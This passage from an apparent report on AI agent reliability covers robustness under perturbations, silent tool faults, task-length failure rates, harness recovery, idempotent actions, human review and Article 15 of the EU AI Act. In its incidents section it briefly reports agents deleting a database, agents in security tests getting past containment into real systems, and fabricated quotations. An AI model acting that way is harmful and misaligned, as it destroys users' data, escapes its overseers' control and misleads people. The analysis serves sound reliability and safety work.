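C is the most robust by points lost, A by share lost, and B by recovery rate. More capable agents look more fragile when measured by points lost and more robust when measured by share lost, while recovery rates show no steady trend with capability.

In real results, too, the order of models can depend on whether degradation is measured in points or relative to the starting score. On Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 lost 9.0 points from a starting score of 32.0, a relative degradation of 28.1%, while Qwen3.8-Max lost 4.9 points from 12.0, or 40.8%.

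*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific problems over several turns and found that agents with higher clean accuracy can lose more under perturbation. This is partly automatic if the loss is counted in points, because an agent with a higher score has more points to lose. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks with injected faults, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. Larger models sometimes lost fewer points, but two models with clean scores of about 90% on telecoms tasks still lost 20 or 21 points. The paper doesn't claim a scaling law, because the models and tasks differed in too many ways.

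### Where stronger models do better

Renamed symbols show the clearest progress: in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost its whole score and Gemini 3.1 Pro very little.

Results with decoy tools are similar. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) measures how often agents choose tools placed as traps. The rate was 37.8% for the small Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The trend isn't perfect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro chose slightly more decoys than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

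Stronger models are also harder to steer towards a bad purchase. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in a simulated shop whose interests differ from the customer's. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase in 51.7% of cases at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Its smaller relatives, Terra and Luna, scored 11.7% and 0% at low effort. Size made no difference in the older GPT-5 family, where all three versions scored 0%, and GPT-5.5 stopped improving at about 50% even with more reasoning effort. The models still choose better when nothing in the shop steers them.

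Comparing reasoning settings is particularly useful because the model stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. The comparison suggests that some failures under perturbation happen because the agent reasons too little.

### Where they don't yet

Greater capability has helped much less against silent tool faults. In ToolMaze, MiniMax-M2.7 scored about 20 percentage points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 without faults, but nearly four points above it when a tool silently returned one wrong result.

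The prompt that warned of tool failures changed this order. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved greatly, while MiniMax stayed at about 9% and the largest Qwen model reached only 10%. The stronger models could evidently catch many of these faults but didn't look for them unprompted. Both views are therefore partly right, since more capable agents can notice more when they check, but capability doesn't determine whether they check. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of only 28% of silent transient faults, compared with 81% of explicit ones.

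*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports a similar gap. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections were probably coincidental.

Reasoning models in that study detected 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their plans more often. Their recovery rates were not measurably different. Reasoning did help in *CAVEAT*, where the task was different. A shopper can find the best purchase by comparing the options more carefully, but an agent that receives a plausible wrong value may have nothing to check it against unless it makes another call, however much it reasons about the first reply.

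Rewording is harder to place, because the leading models' losses in the Princeton study depended so much on the benchmark.

### The newest models, controlling robots

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are too new to have been included in the tool-fault studies by Zhu, Iannillo and Rabanser. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four as controllers of simulated robots. The models had to follow simple instructions, such as picking up a block of a certain colour, first in normal conditions and then with one of five changes: different lighting or background, a moved camera, degraded images, a reworded instruction, or a different starting position for the robot.

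| Model | Normal score | Perturbed score | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 80.4 | 18.9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 79.3 | 17.3 | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 70.4 | 25.1 | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 73.4 | 12.5 | 15% |

Argon had the lowest normal score and lost the least by either measure. The order of the models is provisional because Argon ran at medium reasoning effort while the others ran at high, and each model attempted each case only once.

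Degraded images lowered Sol's score by 77 points, by far the largest drop, compared with 20 for Opus. If the five changes count equally in the overall average, Sol lost an average of only about 12 points on the other four, less than Astra or Opus. Sol is therefore either the most fragile of the four models or one of the more robust, depending on whether the test includes degraded images.

Even Astra, which had an almost perfect normal score, lost 13 points when only the wording of the instruction changed. Paimon, a robot-control system that leads the same benchmark, went from 89.6 to 86.5 over all five changes, a loss of 3%. It was trained differently and ran in a different setup, so the comparison is loose, but three of the four language models had higher normal scores and all of them lost a much larger share.

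## What the results imply for agents in use

GPT-6 Astra scored 80.4 when testers changed the lighting, the camera or the wording of its instructions. It wouldn't fail one job in five in a warehouse with fixed lights and cameras. Testers choose how many runs include a disturbance, but the failure rate in use also depends on how often each disturbance occurs there.

Suppose a company has tested its delivery agent under four conditions and knows from its logs how common each one is:

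| Condition | Share of deliveries | Failure rate in the test | Failures per 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0% | 2% | 190 |
| Oddly worded request | 4.0% | 10% | 40 |
| Tool returns an error message | 0.9% | 40% | 36 |
| Tool returns a false result | 0.1% | 90% | 9 |
| All | 100% | | 275 |

The failure rate in use is the sum of *w* × *f* over all conditions, where *w* is the share of deliveries under a condition and *f* is the failure rate under that condition. Here it is 2.75%. The plain average of the four test results is 35.5%, which would be the failure rate in use only if each condition applied to a quarter of deliveries.

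Halving the failures in normal conditions would save 95 deliveries, while handling every false result correctly would save only nine. The relative benefit of these improvements can change even if the agent stays the same. If the depot installs new software and false results increase from 0.1% to 2% of deliveries, the overall failure rate rises to 4.4%, although every test score is unchanged.

The shares have to come from records of use. Bug reports, from which Iannillo and colleagues took their fault mix, don't show how many calls went well. Pan and colleagues argue that calculating a rate from an incident count requires a record of exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report both miles driven and the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 such events from four companies and found that ranking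 the companies by number of events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the fall from chance. For agents, tool calls or hours of work could serve as the measure of exposure.

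The failure rates from the test can also be higher than those in ordinary use, because some testers, such as Wang and colleagues, look for the most damaging version of each disturbance.

### Rare failures with large costs

A failure rate gives a late parcel and a deleted database equal weight. Suppose one agent fails 2.75% of deliveries, and each failure costs 20 euros. A second agent fails only 2%, at the same cost per failure, but once in 100,000 deliveries it also deletes the company's order database, which costs 200,000 euros. The deletions lower the second agent's success rate only from 98% to 97.999%, but they raise the average cost of its failures from 0.40 to 2.40 euros per delivery, compared with 0.55 euros for the first agent.

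In Pan and colleagues' formula, risk is roughly the probability of a violation times its average severity. This is better than a success rate, but it can still hide a severe failure, so the two parts are more useful separately. On Princeton University's reliability tracker, where 1 is best, one of the leading agents scores 0.94 for following rules, 0.47 for the severity of the harm when it breaks them, and 0.97 for safety overall. The overall score is consistent with multiplying the two shortfalls and subtracting the result from 1 (1 − 0.06 × 0.53 ≈ 0.97), which would explain why it is close to perfect even though the agent's violations are serious on average.

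A test of 1,000 deliveries would also have only a 1% chance of including one of the deletions. When a test finds no failures at all, the rule of three gives a limit on what it may have missed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single failure in the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%.

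The runs also have to be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Fifteen attempts at each of 20 tasks make 300 runs, but if the agent always fails on a kind of task that makes up one in a hundred, there is an 82% chance that the 20 tasks include none of that kind. If false tool results affect one delivery in a thousand, 300 ordinary deliveries would probably include none. Fault injection is valuable because it supplies cases that ordinary testing rarely includes.

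### Failure over long tasks

A longer task gives disturbances more chances to occur, and the agent's own mistakes may accumulate in the same way.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task by how long it takes a human expert and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

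*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the length it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The length completed 80% of the time is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 of *h*. Ord thought such a pattern would suggest that long tasks are chains of steps in which any failed step fails the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to his model's prediction given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. On METR's original suite it completed 289-minute tasks half the time, so Ord's model predicts 80% success on 93-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

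METR fits a different curve, which falls less steeply for long tasks and more steeply for short ones. The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that a business would want:

| Required success rate | Constant chance of failure | METR's type of curve, through 289 and 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
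| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The figures in the bottom row of both columns are too uncertain to rely on. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, say their data can't support confident estimates even at 95%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate and concluded that an agent's chance of failing declines as the task proceeds. There is another explanation, which he had mentioned in a footnote the year before. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance:

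| Task length | Success rate | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 hours | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| 3 hours | 54.8% | 11.0% |
| 4 hours | 51.2% | 6.6% |

The chance of failure is constant for each task. The overall chance seems to fall as tasks get longer because the successes come increasingly from the easy half.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can't separate the two explanations when the 80% length is at most a quarter of the 50% length. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is less than a tenth. Repeated runs can help separate them. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same two-hour task both succeed is 51.2%, the same as the success rate on four-hour tasks. The two are always equal if the chance of failure is constant within each task. If it fell during a task, two short runs would both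 succeed less often than one long run, because each would include the risky early part. If it rose, both would succeed more often than the long run.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence that the chance of failure fell for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, the evidence suggested that it rose. In the newer data, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The data also can't confirm the method's assumptions that difficulty is distributed in the same way among short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

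The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is good evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but it does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. If tasks vary in difficulty, a task's length alone would be a poor guide to whether the agent can do it. A company would then learn more by running the agent repeatedly on its own short tasks than by extrapolating from a 50% figure.

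METR (2026) has since expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its January 2026 results, Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, but a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. All these tasks can be scored automatically, and Ord notes that they involve no other agents and place few limits on resources, so the figures were measured under rather favourable conditions.

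### Recovery by the harness

A developer can leave recovery to the model, perhaps with a warning like the one in ToolMaze, or build it into the harness. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* tests a harness that classifies each fault and chooses a matching response. It waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites malformed arguments, refetches outdated documents, and checks conflicting sources against a third. A verifier then inspects the result.

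On 100 simulated tasks with faults at six rates, this targeted recovery completed 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for plain retrying and 93.8% for replanning from the start. A fixed sequence of calls with no recovery completed 70.1%. The advantage was largest when the harness could make only one attempt at recovery:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
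| Targeted recovery | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Replan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

With five attempts, retrying was nearly as good, so targeted recovery is most useful when attempts are slow, expensive or risky. Targeted recovery helped most with outdated documents, where it completed every task and retrying completed 73%. When a tool was unavailable, even targeted recovery completed only 75% of tasks.

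The harness needed the verifier to catch silent faults. It returned no wrong answers with the verifier, but 13% to 18% of answers were wrong without it. However, the tools were simulated and the faults followed templates written for the experiment, so they were much easier to catch than faults in real data would be. A small test with a live model found no difference between the methods, because all three succeeded in all 30 of their runs. By the rule of three, 30 successes in 30 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

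### Actions that must not happen twice

When the loading tool's reply gets lost, a retry may load a second parcel. The standard protection is to make the action idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The harness gives each action an identifier, and the depot's system does not carry out a second request with the same identifier.

This still doesn't tell the harness whether the parcel is on the truck. In November 2026, Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two problems separately. The full harness recorded each action in a ledger before sending it, used identifiers, and after a fault asked the target system what had happened. Xu calls this last step reconciliation. These are the results on Linux when a reply was lost or delayed:

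| Harness | Action repeated | Outcome left uncertain | Eventually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ledger or identifiers | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ledger and identifiers, no reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full harness | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The most important result is in the middle row, where the harness never repeated an action but also never found out whether the action had happened. Crashes gave much the same result. In 200 runs with a crash or a repeated request, the full harness repeated no actions and the simpler ones repeated 117. When a crash came after an action had taken effect, the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 cases without reconciliation.

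One kind of action never took effect twice, even without protection. It changed a case from one state to another only if the case was still in the first state, so a second request failed. A depot could similarly accept "load this parcel" only while that parcel is on the dock.

The full harness handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so when saving failed, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and its thousands of trials replay recorded model responses from only 24 cases against a small database built for the study. The distinction is sound, because an identifier can prevent a second action but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The target system has to support identifiers and queries, and a company can't add these to another firm's service.

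### Incidents and what the suites cover

Most suites could not reproduce the 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a database, because they damage an agent's information or tools and record whether it still completes the task. A test for this kind of failure needs a working tool that can destroy data, an instruction not to use it, and a check that the data still exists after every run, including runs in which the agent completed its task.

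Other incidents are closer to existing tests. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Pan and colleagues list a report by Deloitte Australia with an invented court quotation, a chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada customer about bereavement fares, and security tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems. Not all of these systems were planning agents, but their failures can occur in one:

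| Incident | Closest test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Checks for broken rules | Permanent damage, unless the tools can cause it |
| New York's changing answers | Repeated runs | An answer that is wrong every time, unless the test also scores accuracy |
| Deloitte's invented quotation | Scoring answers as correct, fabricated or honest failures | Fabrication when no tool has failed |
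| Air Canada's wrong advice | Comparing what the agent said with the records | The cost to a customer who relies on it |
| Agents that reached real systems | None of the suites for tool faults or rewording | Actions outside the test environment |

In the Replit case and the security tests, what the agent could do mattered as much as how well it planned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a database incident in which the agent could reach both the main data and its backup. A warning in the prompt would not have removed that access, but storing the backup out of the agent's reach would have limited the damage from the same mistake.

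### Agents that act alone

Fewer of an agent's mistakes do harm when a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Researchers at Princeton University therefore distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

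A company can set a threshold by working backwards from the failure rate it can tolerate. Suppose it accepts one failed delivery in 1,000. The agent in the first example fails 27.5 in 1,000, so reviewers would have to catch about 96% of the failures. They may manage this with error messages, but a reviewer who sees only the agent's claim that the parcel is on board won't catch a false loading report. Reviewers must also be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a system can carry out a change even after a reviewer rejects it.

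Scores on Princeton University's tracker suggest that reviewing only the cases in which an agent has low confidence, as a company might do to save time, would work poorly. When one success and one failure were compared at random, the success had the higher confidence between 54% and 75% of the time, depending on the agent. Guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent, which was right 80% of the time, was one of the two at 54%.

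Princeton University researchers expect agents that act alone in critical infrastructure or public safety to need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent came close. Such reliability would also be hard to demonstrate. Even an agent that never failed in the study's 955 ordinary attempts, five at each of 191 tasks, would not have shown 99.9% reliability, because 955 independent successes still allow a failure rate of about 0.3%.

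The researchers recommend setting separate thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, based on how the agent will be used. They also recommend retesting agents regularly, because providers keep updating their models, and having a way to undo an agent's actions, which matters most when nobody checks them first. For example, a company could let an agent rebook a delivery without approval, since the company can reverse the booking, but require approval before the agent deletes a customer's record.

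### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) will require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, but it sets no numerical threshold. It specifically mentions problems arising from interaction with people or other systems, which would include errors caused by a confused customer or a broken tool. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

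The article doesn't prescribe fault injection or any other particular test. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, so an agent that only arranges parcel deliveries would probably fall outside it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.
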